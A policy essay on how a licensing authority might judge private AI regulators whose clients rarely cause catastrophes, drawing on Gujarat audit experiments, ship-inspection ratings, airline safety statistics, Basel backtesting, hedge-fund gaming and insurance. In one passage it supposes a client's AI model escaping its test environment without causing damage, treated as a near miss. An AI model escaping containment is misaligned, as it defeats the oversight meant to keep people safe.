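Gujarat's more polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors were skipping some measurements.

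Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 as they were. The new system had four parts:

- Researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditors a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees.
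- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, where auditors did not know their readings might be rechecked. For soot and dust, these auditors had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with a fifth of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

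Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance. Factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. According to 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the research, Gujarat's pollution control board responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. So the old system's false readings did not come only from a few dishonest firms that an authority could have found and removed. If the same is true of private AI regulators, changing who pays them may achieve more than working out which ones are lax. The experiment cannot show which of the new system's four parts mattered most, because every factory in that system got all of them.

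Duflo and colleagues also used the rechecks to score individual audit firms. For each pollutant, they subtracted the recheck from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the rechecks. They averaged these differences separately for air and water and took the mean of the two. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

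These individual scores were probably much noisier than the overall result. In the second year, 27 firms audited 164 factories under the new system, visiting each factory three times. If the colleges rechecked a fifth of those visits, they rechecked fewer than four per firm on average. That was enough for setting bonuses, but it would have been weak evidence for closing a firm down.

### Ship inspectors with short records

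Classification societies have individual ratings based on how often port officials find serious faults in the ships each society has certified. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) is an agreement under which European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports. Officials can detain a ship until its owner fixes a serious problem. If they judge that the society responsible for the ship's certificates should have dealt with the fault, the detention also counts against the society.

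Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) rates every society with at least 60 inspections in three years. The formula starts from an allowable detention rate of 2%. With N inspections, a society's expected number of detentions at that rate is 0.02N, and the two limits for an average performance are

0.02N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98))

The square root is the standard deviation of the number of detentions, 1.645 is the value for 95% confidence, and 0.5 adjusts for detentions coming in whole numbers. A society with more detentions than the upper limit gets a low rating, and one with fewer than the lower limit gets a high rating. The Paris MoU separates low from very low by raising the 2% in steps of one percentage point and repeating the calculation.

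For 2023 to 2025, the table has 11 high ratings, 18 medium, three low and none very low. One of the low ratings is for a catch-all group of other organisations. Paris MoU (2026) counts 31 individual bodies that reached the minimum, two more than a year earlier. Since 1 July 2026, their ratings have been used to help choose which ships to inspect.

| Organisation | Inspections | Detentions | Lower and upper limits | Rating |
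|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 335 and 399 | High |
| Russian Maritime Register of Shipping | 146 | 0 | 0 and 6 | High |
| Intermaritime Certification Services | 78 | 0 | 0 and 4 | High |
| Croatian Register of Shipping | 220 | 1 | 0 and 8 | Medium |
| Macosnar Corporation | 60 | 1 | 0 and 3 | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 1 and 10 | Low |

The system works well for a classification society like DNV, whose detention rate over thousands of inspections is about a fourteenth of the allowable rate. It can also identify a poor performer such as the Bulgarian Register, whose rate is 4%.

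Small organisations are harder to rate. By the formula alone, no society with fewer than about 180 inspections could earn a high rating, because the lower limit would be below zero before rounding. The Paris MoU nevertheless gives high ratings to Intermaritime and the Russian Register, apparently because neither had a detention. But if Intermaritime's true detention rate were 2%, it would have a 21% chance of going 78 inspections without a detention. The Croatian Register has a lower rating, even though its single detention in 220 inspections is better evidence of quality, since a society with a 2% rate would do that well only about 6% of the time.

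The method will change on 6 July 2027. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* explains that a society will rate high if its detention rate is below the overall average, low if it is at least twice the average, and medium in between. The Paris MoU will drop the minimum of 60 inspections and use separate criteria for societies with few inspections, so that one detention cannot immediately give them a low rating.

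They will need that protection. Societies' average detention rate in 2025 was 0.43%. At that rate, an average society with 100 inspections would have a 35% chance of at least one detention, and a single detention would put its rate at 1%, more than twice the average. The separate criteria also need to stop a short clean record from earning a high rating, as can happen now.

The new method will also count a serious fault against whichever society issued or endorsed the relevant certificate, and port officials will no longer have to say whether the society was to blame. That removes a subjective judgement, but a society could then be penalised for damage that a careless shipowner caused after its last survey. Connecticut's requirement to find a deficiency in the private regulator's own work addresses this problem by keeping the judgement about blame.

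Port officials have a big advantage over an AI licensing authority. They made 16,474 inspections in 2025, about 45 a day, and used the same international rules whichever classification society had certified the ship, so they could compare the societies without waiting for ships to sink.

### Airlines and fatal crashes

Fatal airline crashes are rare even though the number of flights is enormous. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent decades comparing the risk of dying on scheduled flights in different parts of the world. His studies compare airlines by country, but comparing regulators poses the same statistical problem.

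One of Barnett's measures, death risk per flight, is the proportion of passengers killed in each crash, summed over all crashes and divided by the number of flights. A crash that kills every passenger counts as 1, however full the plane was, and a crash that kills a tenth of the passengers counts as 0.1.

Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*, used data for 2008 to 2017 to put this risk at 1 in 21.6 million in the traditional First World, which includes the United States, Western Europe and Japan. It was 1 in 7.5 million in a group of advancing countries and 1 in 800,000 in less developed ones. The 27-fold gap between the safest and least safe groups was far too large to be due to chance.

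Barnett found no sign that some First World countries were safer than others. The p-value was above 50%, so luck alone would produce at least this much variation in their records more than half the time. Barnett takes this as strong support for treating the countries as one group. The same result would also be expected if the countries differed moderately but had too few crashes for the difference to show.

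Even groups of countries can be hard to tell apart on safety. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) examined about 150 million flights from 2008 to 2012. The advancing countries had three times the death risk per flight of the richest group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test used the same reasoning as the earlier comparison of two private regulators. Advancing countries had 27% of the two groups' flights, so if both groups were equally safe, each fatal crash had a 27% chance of involving one of the advancing countries' flights.

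The published risks imply the equivalent of at most 12 crashes without survivors in the two groups combined. An 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference would have required about 20 such crashes. Five years of flights across dozens of countries were therefore too few to confirm a difference that, if real, would matter a great deal to passengers.

Individual airlines are even harder to compare. An airline that makes a million flights a year at the First World's average risk would average the equivalent of one crash without survivors every 22 years. That is close to the lax regulator's rate of one catastrophe every 25 years in the running example. It would take about 270 years to show that such an airline was four times as dangerous as a rival of the same size.

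Barnett also compared airlines on the same kind of route, which is similar to comparing two examiners at the same bank. From 2000 to 2005, the death risk per flight was 1 in 1.5 million on airlines from the developing world and 1 in 13 million on First World airlines (Barnett 2006). But the two groups mostly fly in different places. On routes between First World and developing world cities, Barnett (2005) found that both had a risk of 1 in 1.5 million from 2000 to 2004.

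This suggests that the routes, with their airports and air traffic control, were more to blame than the airlines. Comparing airlines only on these routes is fairer but less precise, because the routes carry only some of the world's flights and the estimates probably rest on very few crashes. The true values may therefore differ even though the two figures are equal.

Linked events can distort even a national safety record. Barnett put the death risk on domestic First World flights at zero for 2000 to 2005, evidently leaving out terrorism. With the four crashes of 11 September 2001 included, all of which had the same cause, the risk on American domestic jets from 2000 to 2004 was 1 in 10 million, worse than the 1 in 15 million of the 1990s.

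These comparisons are getting harder as flying gets safer, because there are fewer crashes to compare. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

### Five AI regulators with ten clients

Suppose the five private regulators in the running example each oversee two of ten developers. The licensing authority could rotate the developers among the regulators, as was done with the banks, or assign them at random, as in Gujarat. Either way, a regulator's record would not depend on which clients it attracted.

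Neither would produce more catastrophes, so telling the lax regulator from a rigorous one would still take about 310 years. Rotation would also make a catastrophe harder to interpret, because a developer could train a model under one regulator and release it under a second, and the catastrophe could happen under a third. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison because each rating clearly belonged to the examiner who gave it.

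Random assignment also works less well with so few clients. Even with 375 factories submitting audits in Gujarat, 34% of those under the old system had a particular kind of air filter, compared with 24% of those under the new one. With ten developers, the imbalances could be much worse. If two of the ten are reckless, at least three of the five regulators will have no reckless client, and there is a one in nine chance that one regulator will get both.

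Assigning clients to regulators and fixing their fees would undo part of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, in which developers choose their regulator. Regulators would have less reason to be lax, but also less reason to find cheaper ways of doing good work. Gujarat's experience suggests that the tradeoff might be worthwhile, since competition there had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly.

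Rechecks are more promising because they can supply a common outcome. The authority could hire an independent team to repeat a random sample of the safety tests that each regulator had accepted as passed. Suppose, for illustration, that the team finds that 20% of the lax regulator's sampled passes were wrong, compared with 5% of a rigorous one's, which is the same fourfold ratio as in the running example. The authority would need about 62 rechecks per regulator for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% false alarm rate. It would need about 100 if it lowered the false alarm rate to 1% to allow for testing all five regulators.

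That assumes the rechecks are independent, but tests on the same developer's models are likely to fail together. If the correlation between those tests were even 0.05, 100 rechecks of a regulator with two clients would provide only as much information as 29 independent ones. No number of rechecks could provide more information than 40 independent ones, so the authority could never reach the 62 it needs.

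Rotating regulators among developers would help here. If every regulator oversaw all ten developers in turn, about 85 rechecks per regulator would give as much information as 62 independent ones, and each regulator would have had the same clients. If each regulator took on a new pair of developers every six months, to match the FRONTIER Act's reporting schedule, the full rotation would take two and a half years. However, regulators would have only six months to understand each developer's systems, which may be too short for good oversight. The authority could instead keep each developer's main regulator in place and rotate a second one that only runs tests.

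The rechecking team would also have to be independent. Gujarat used engineering colleges that never audited this class of factory, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. There may be few people who can recheck tests of frontier models and do not work for a developer, a private regulator or a rival that would gain from finding mistakes.

Repeating a regulator's tests can show that it was careless or dishonest, but not that it failed to run an important test. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, so they would have missed any pollutant the auditors did not measure. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could deal with this, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the authority could give all five regulators the same model with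 several hidden flaws and count how many each finds. They would all face the same client at the same time, although a regulator that recognised the exercise might try harder than usual.

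## Licensing decisions when the record is inconclusive

Until it has results from rechecks or hidden flaws, a licensing authority may have to decide whether to renew licences with little more than a count of catastrophes. It can go wrong by keeping a lax regulator or by removing a rigorous one. Let K be the cost of keeping a lax regulator, R the cost of removing a rigorous one, and p the chance that the regulator in question is lax. Revoking its licence is the better bet if

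p × K > (1 − p) × R

K and R both depend on who would replace the regulator. Suppose one in five applicants is lax, as in the running example, so that a replacement has an average catastrophe rate of 0.016 a year. Replacing a lax regulator then prevents 0.024 catastrophes a year on average, and replacing a rigorous one adds 0.006. If nothing else mattered, K would be four times R, and the authority should revoke whenever p is above 20%, the chance that the replacement is lax.

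After one catastrophe in the running example, p is 50% for the regulator that had it. Replacing that regulator would prevent an average of 0.036 catastrophes over the next four years. But a new regulator needs time to learn how each developer's systems work. If its oversight were no better than a lax regulator's for the first year, the benefit would fall by two-thirds, to 0.012 catastrophes prevented. That is worth $12 million if a catastrophe does $1 billion of damage, and $600 million if it does $50 billion. A long legal fight and the disruption to clients could easily cost $12 million. So the right decision may depend more on how bad catastrophes are than on anything in the regulator's record.

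### Revoking after the first catastrophe

An authority might prefer a simple rule, such as revoking the licence of any regulator under which a catastrophe occurs. The table compares this rule with two alternatives over four years in the running example. The last row again assumes, for illustration, that in 60% of catastrophes under lax regulators and 10% of those under rigorous ones, investigators find that the regulator never tested the failed safeguard.

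| When the authority revokes | Chance that the lax regulator loses its licence | Chance for each rigorous regulator | Share of expected revocations that hit rigorous regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one catastrophe | 15% | 4% | 51% |
| After two catastrophes | 1.2% | 0.08% | 21% |
| After one catastrophe, if the regulator never tested the failed safeguard | 9% | 0.4% | 15% |

If the authority revokes a licence after the first catastrophe, the lax regulator still stays in business 85% of the time, and about half of the revocations are mistakes. Waiting for a second catastrophe avoids most of these mistakes, but the authority would then almost never revoke a licence. Adding an investigation is a better compromise, though the lax regulator would still keep its licence about 91% of the time.

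### The traffic light for banks' risk models

Banking supervisors face the same two errors when they judge banks' risk models, and they publish the chance of each. Every day, a bank's model estimates how much the bank could lose on its trading, and the actual loss should exceed this estimate on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the days with larger losses, called exceptions, over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions in that time.

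The table combines the zones and error rates in *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, published by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. The last three columns show the errors supervisors would make if they rejected every model with at least the number of exceptions in that row.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier for the bank's capital requirement | Accurate models rejected | Models with a 2% exception rate accepted | Models with a 4% exception rate accepted |
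|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | – | – | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 2.7% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 6.3% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 12.5% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 21.5% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 32.8% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 45.5% |

The Basel Committee rejected a single cut-off for the number of exceptions because none would make both errors rare. It created the amber zone for results that could come from either a good or a bad model. A bank in this zone has to hold more capital but can normally keep using its model. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors may ban a model in the amber zone only if it has severe problems. In the red zone, they automatically raise the capital requirement by a third or ban the model.

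Banks must also document and explain every exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the original version of the system, treats a miscalculation as more serious than a sudden market movement that nearly every model would have missed. The Committee did not want to penalise banks "solely for bad luck".

The rates in the last column of the table happen to match those in the running example, but they are per day instead of per year. A bad model has an exception rate of 0.04 per day and an accurate one has 0.01. After a year of trading (250 days), a cut-off of five exceptions catches 97% of models that bad. A licensing authority would have to watch each regulator for 250 years to run the same test.

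Applying Basel's definitions to four years of catastrophes would leave no green zone. The amber zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. A rigorous regulator has a 96% chance of no catastrophes in four years, so its amber zone would start at zero. The red zone would start at two. The Basel Committee designed the formula for larger counts, but the result is fairly sensible, because four clean years are not a good enough reason to call a regulator rigorous.

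An authority could still use a milder response when results are ambiguous. After one catastrophe, it could order extra rechecks, shorten the regulator's licence and stop it from taking new clients. Each rigorous regulator would have a 4% chance of facing these measures undeservedly, but bad luck would not put it out of business.

### Why laxity can pay

A lax regulator saves money every year and will probably finish its term without a catastrophe. Suppose lax oversight saves $5 million a year compared with rigorous oversight, or $20 million over four years. If the authority revokes a regulator's licence after the first catastrophe, being lax raises the chance of losing the licence from 4% to 15%. A regulator interested only in money would choose to be lax unless it expected to earn more than about $184 million from the licence after those four years. That seems a lot for a small organisation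 with one or two clients.

Fund managers can similarly take large risks that don't show in their returns in most years. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, imagine a manager called Oz who starts a fund with $100 million. Oz sells 111 options for $100,000 each, and each option pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens that year. Oz puts all the money into government bonds that pay 4%. The fund appears to have earned more than 15% if the event does not happen, but investors lose almost everything if it does.

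Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a loss. On average, the scheme earns him more than $19 million in fees over that time, even though he has no skill.

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any series of above-market returns. A fair bet can turn $1 into $1.03 with probability 1/1.03, and into nothing otherwise. A manager who makes this bet every year for ten years has a 1/1.03^10 = 74% chance of seeming to beat the market by 3% a year.

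*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their past returns. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after losses does not solve the problem unless managers also reveal what they invest in.

A penalty large enough to keep out unskilled fund managers also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose a manager must put down a deposit d and will lose it if the fund does badly. Let P be the factor by which a skilled manager can outgrow the market. A skilled manager could have earned d(P − 1) above the market by investing the deposit instead, so will run the fund only if the fee f is greater than that. An unskilled imitator earns the fee with probability 1/P and otherwise loses the deposit, so running the fund is worthwhile if f/P is greater than d(1 − 1/P). This simplifies to the same condition, f > d(P − 1).

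Like Oz, a lax regulator usually has a record that looks as good as a skilled competitor's until disaster strikes. A good record is even easier for a lax regulator to fake than for an unskilled fund manager. The fund manager has only a 3% chance of faking returns 20% above the market for 20 years, but the best record a private regulator can have is zero catastrophes, and most lax regulators will still have that after four years.

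The result about penalties does not apply to regulators, though, because it depends on skilled managers being able to earn more than anyone else on the money they deposit, and rigorous regulators have no such ability. If every regulator had to deposit $184 million and forfeit it after a catastrophe, being lax would no longer be profitable. A rigorous regulator would lose about $7 million of its deposit on average over four years, and could charge higher fees to cover the loss. But finding $184 million would be difficult, and a regulator with less than that to lose may still prefer to be lax.

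Foster and Young's call for transparency is easier to follow, because an authority can demand to see a regulator's tests. They also note that Oz could close his failed fund and start another under a new name. An authority that revokes a licence should keep track of the regulator's owners and senior staff, because they could likewise start a new regulator under another name.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

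Officials reviewing a catastrophe may think less of a reasonable decision because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles. The students knew the outcome as well as everything relevant that the decision maker had known. They rated the decision maker's thinking and competence more highly when the outcome was good.

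One of these experiments originally had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists the replication as successful.

A licensing authority, unlike those students, does not know everything the regulator knew or did, so it is right to treat a catastrophe as some evidence of laxity, up to the limit of 4 to 1 in the running example. But officials may count the catastrophe twice, first as evidence that the regulator is lax and again when they treat its ordinary omissions as negligence because of what followed. The authority could reduce this risk by having experts grade every regulator's testing each year. After a catastrophe, it could then consult grades given without hindsight.

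Good luck can also mislead people. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses, where chance helped to prevent a failure, than from obvious failures. They say managers count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. Schneier (2015) quotes later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. In that research, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risks.

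A private regulator's record would stay clean if a client's model escaped its test environment but did no damage. Officials might take the clean record as a sign that the regulator's safeguards work, even though only luck prevented a catastrophe.

### The case for judging results

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". It supports the FRONTIER Act partly because the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. This principle is attractive because a regulator held accountable only for following procedures has little reason to look for dangers the procedures miss.

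A defender of outcome-based licensing could add that the threat of losing a licence can deter laxity even if the authority rarely punishes the right regulator. If a licence were worth $500 million, the extra 11-point risk of losing it would cost a lax regulator more than it saved by being lax. The authority would not need to know which regulators were lax, because none would want to be. This deterrent works only if regulators expect to keep valuable licences for a long time and think clearly about small risks.

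The Basel Committee made a related argument in 1996. It admitted that its test had limited power to identify bad models but did not consider this a "decisive objection". It preferred a clear, imperfect rule to relying purely on supervisors' judgement. That is a fair defence of a test with 250 observations a year, but it is harder to apply to regulators that will probably have no catastrophes between them in four years.

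Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can also point out that its trigger does not require a catastrophe. Without one, the Under Secretary would need other evidence of inadequate mitigation. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, which would advise on granting and revoking licences. Fathom itself wants government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

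Gillian Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also defend the model in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. They give accident rates and emissions levels as examples of outcomes that government can specify. Authorities can measure both often enough to compare regulators. But the reasons they list for revoking a verifier's licence are misleading plans, lost independence and obsolete methods, none of which is a bad outcome.

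Frequent measurements could make something close to outcome-based licensing work for rare catastrophes too. An authority could recheck 250 of the safety tests a regulator had accepted. If the tests were independent and the authority tolerated errors in 1% of them, it could use Basel's table unchanged. This would measure the regulator's accuracy instead of harm to the public, but the authority could finish within a year.

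### Paying regulators to be vigilant

An authority that can observe unsafe conduct could also reward regulators for preventing it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a mathematical model to argue that one way of doing this, paying regulators for every unsafe company they catch, would backfire.

In the model, each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. In the main example, a rigorous regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. AI companies race each other in pairs and can go faster by skipping safety measures. Each company knows how good its regulator is before deciding whether to skip them. Regulators and companies copy whichever of their peers are doing better.

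Bova and colleagues compare bounties, which regulators receive only for catching unsafe companies, with "vigilant incentives". The government pays vigilant incentives to every regulator but takes the money back from any regulator that it discovers missed unsafe conduct. The table shows a regulator's profit if rigorous oversight costs 1 unit and the government payment is 1.2 units.

| What companies do | Rigorous, with bounties | Lax, with bounties | Rigorous, with vigilant incentives | Lax, with vigilant incentives |
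|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a rigorous regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty scheme, regulators always profit more from being lax. Companies behave well under a rigorous regulator, so it catches nobody and earns no bounties. Regulators learn to stop investing in detection, and companies stay unsafe even where the risk is high enough that society would prefer them to slow down. Under vigilant incentives, rigorous regulators are paid for deterring unsafe conduct, and many more regulators invest in detection.

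The vigilant scheme does not keep every regulator rigorous. If all companies become safe regardless of who oversees them, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a rigorous one only 0.2. Regulators may then become complacent, and unsafe companies can return.

Bova and colleagues also warn against accidental bounties, such as a rating system that gives regulators credit for every violation they report. Regulators might exaggerate violations to earn a better rating. A regulator whose clients had stopped breaking the rules would look idle.

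The vigilant scheme depends on government discovering what regulators miss, and the model assumes that it always does. If government discovers missed conduct with probability q, the payment has to exceed 1/q times the cost of rigorous oversight to make rigour more profitable when companies are safe only under a rigorous regulator. With a 50% chance of discovery, just over twice that cost is enough. If government learned about missed conduct only through catastrophes, and the chance of one was 15%, it would have to pay about seven times the cost. Government therefore still needs rechecks and inspections, and vigilant incentives are a good use for them.

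### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Insurance could give insurers a financial reason to assess a developer accurately before anything goes wrong. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers will choose the most lenient verifier, and he would instead require them to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay the claims, so it would have a reason to hire good evaluators and make cover depend on fixing problems.

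In the running example, suppose an insurer covers one regulator's clients for up to $1 billion per catastrophe. Its expected claims are $40 million a year if the regulator is lax and $10 million if it is rigorous. An insurer that charged every regulator's clients the average of $16 million would lose an average of $24 million a year on the lax regulator's clients, so it would be willing to spend money to find out which regulator is lax.

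But insurers have no more catastrophes to learn from than a licensing authority does. Weil replies that they need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, which they can set high when they have little evidence. Insurers covered satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, and in 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. These examples are good evidence that insurers will sell such policies, but not that the prices were accurate.

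An insurer could end up in Oz's position. If it carelessly charged the lax regulator's clients $16 million a year, it would still have an 85% chance of making money four years in a row. Trout (2025) acknowledges in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. The important difference is that financial supervisors can check today whether an insurer has enough capital to pay a claim, without knowing whether it is good at judging AI. Victims would get compensation even if it was not.

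This protection is limited by how much the insurer can pay. An insurer with $5 billion loses no more from a $50 billion catastrophe than from a $5 billion one, so it has no financial reason to guard against the additional harm. Weil accepts that the most extreme risks would barely affect premiums, and wants public oversight to cover them. He also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing models during tests, help to prevent extreme ones. That is plausible for containment, but less so for safeguards that matter only in a catastrophe.

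Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants the insurance requirement to focus on catastrophes instead of routine harms. He favours a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally one they own jointly. With no rivals, the insurer would not have to cut prices to win business. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety, but it would also mean that the developers partly supervise themselves, which independent regulators are meant to avoid.

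Either version needs government to settle who is liable for what. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers cannot price AI risks without clear liability rules.

### Who has to prove what

With so little evidence, whoever has to prove the case will usually lose. If the authority has to show that a regulator is probably lax, it will fail against every regulator with a clean record. In the running example, one catastrophe raises the probability that a regulator is lax to only 50%, which is not "more likely than not". Two at the same regulator, with separate causes and none elsewhere, would raise it to 80%, but there is only about a 1% chance that the lax regulator will have two in four years. This burden of proof benefits lax regulators at the expense of the people their clients might harm.

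If regulators must instead prove that they are rigorous, the rigorous ones suffer too. An authority that starts out 80% confident that a regulator is rigorous would need 52 years without a catastrophe to become 95% confident. New regulators would fare worst because they have no record. The authority would have to turn them all away or accept some other proof, which large organisations with good lawyers would probably be best at supplying.

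The FRONTIER Act divides the burden in a way that could be hard on a careful regulator. The bill's exception protects only regulators that reported the weakness, so one that missed a flaw despite excellent testing could not use it. Such a regulator would have to argue that the mitigation was acceptable given the foreseeable risks. Regulators might protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. Connecticut's deficiency test is more lenient toward unlucky regulators, but it could also benefit a lax regulator with poor records.

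A fairer rule would make each side prove what it is best placed to know. The regulator should have to show which safeguards it tested, what it found and what it told its client, much as banks must explain their exceptions. The authority should have to show that this work fell short of what a competent regulator would have done. If the regulator cannot produce a record of a test, the authority should be free to assume the test never took place.
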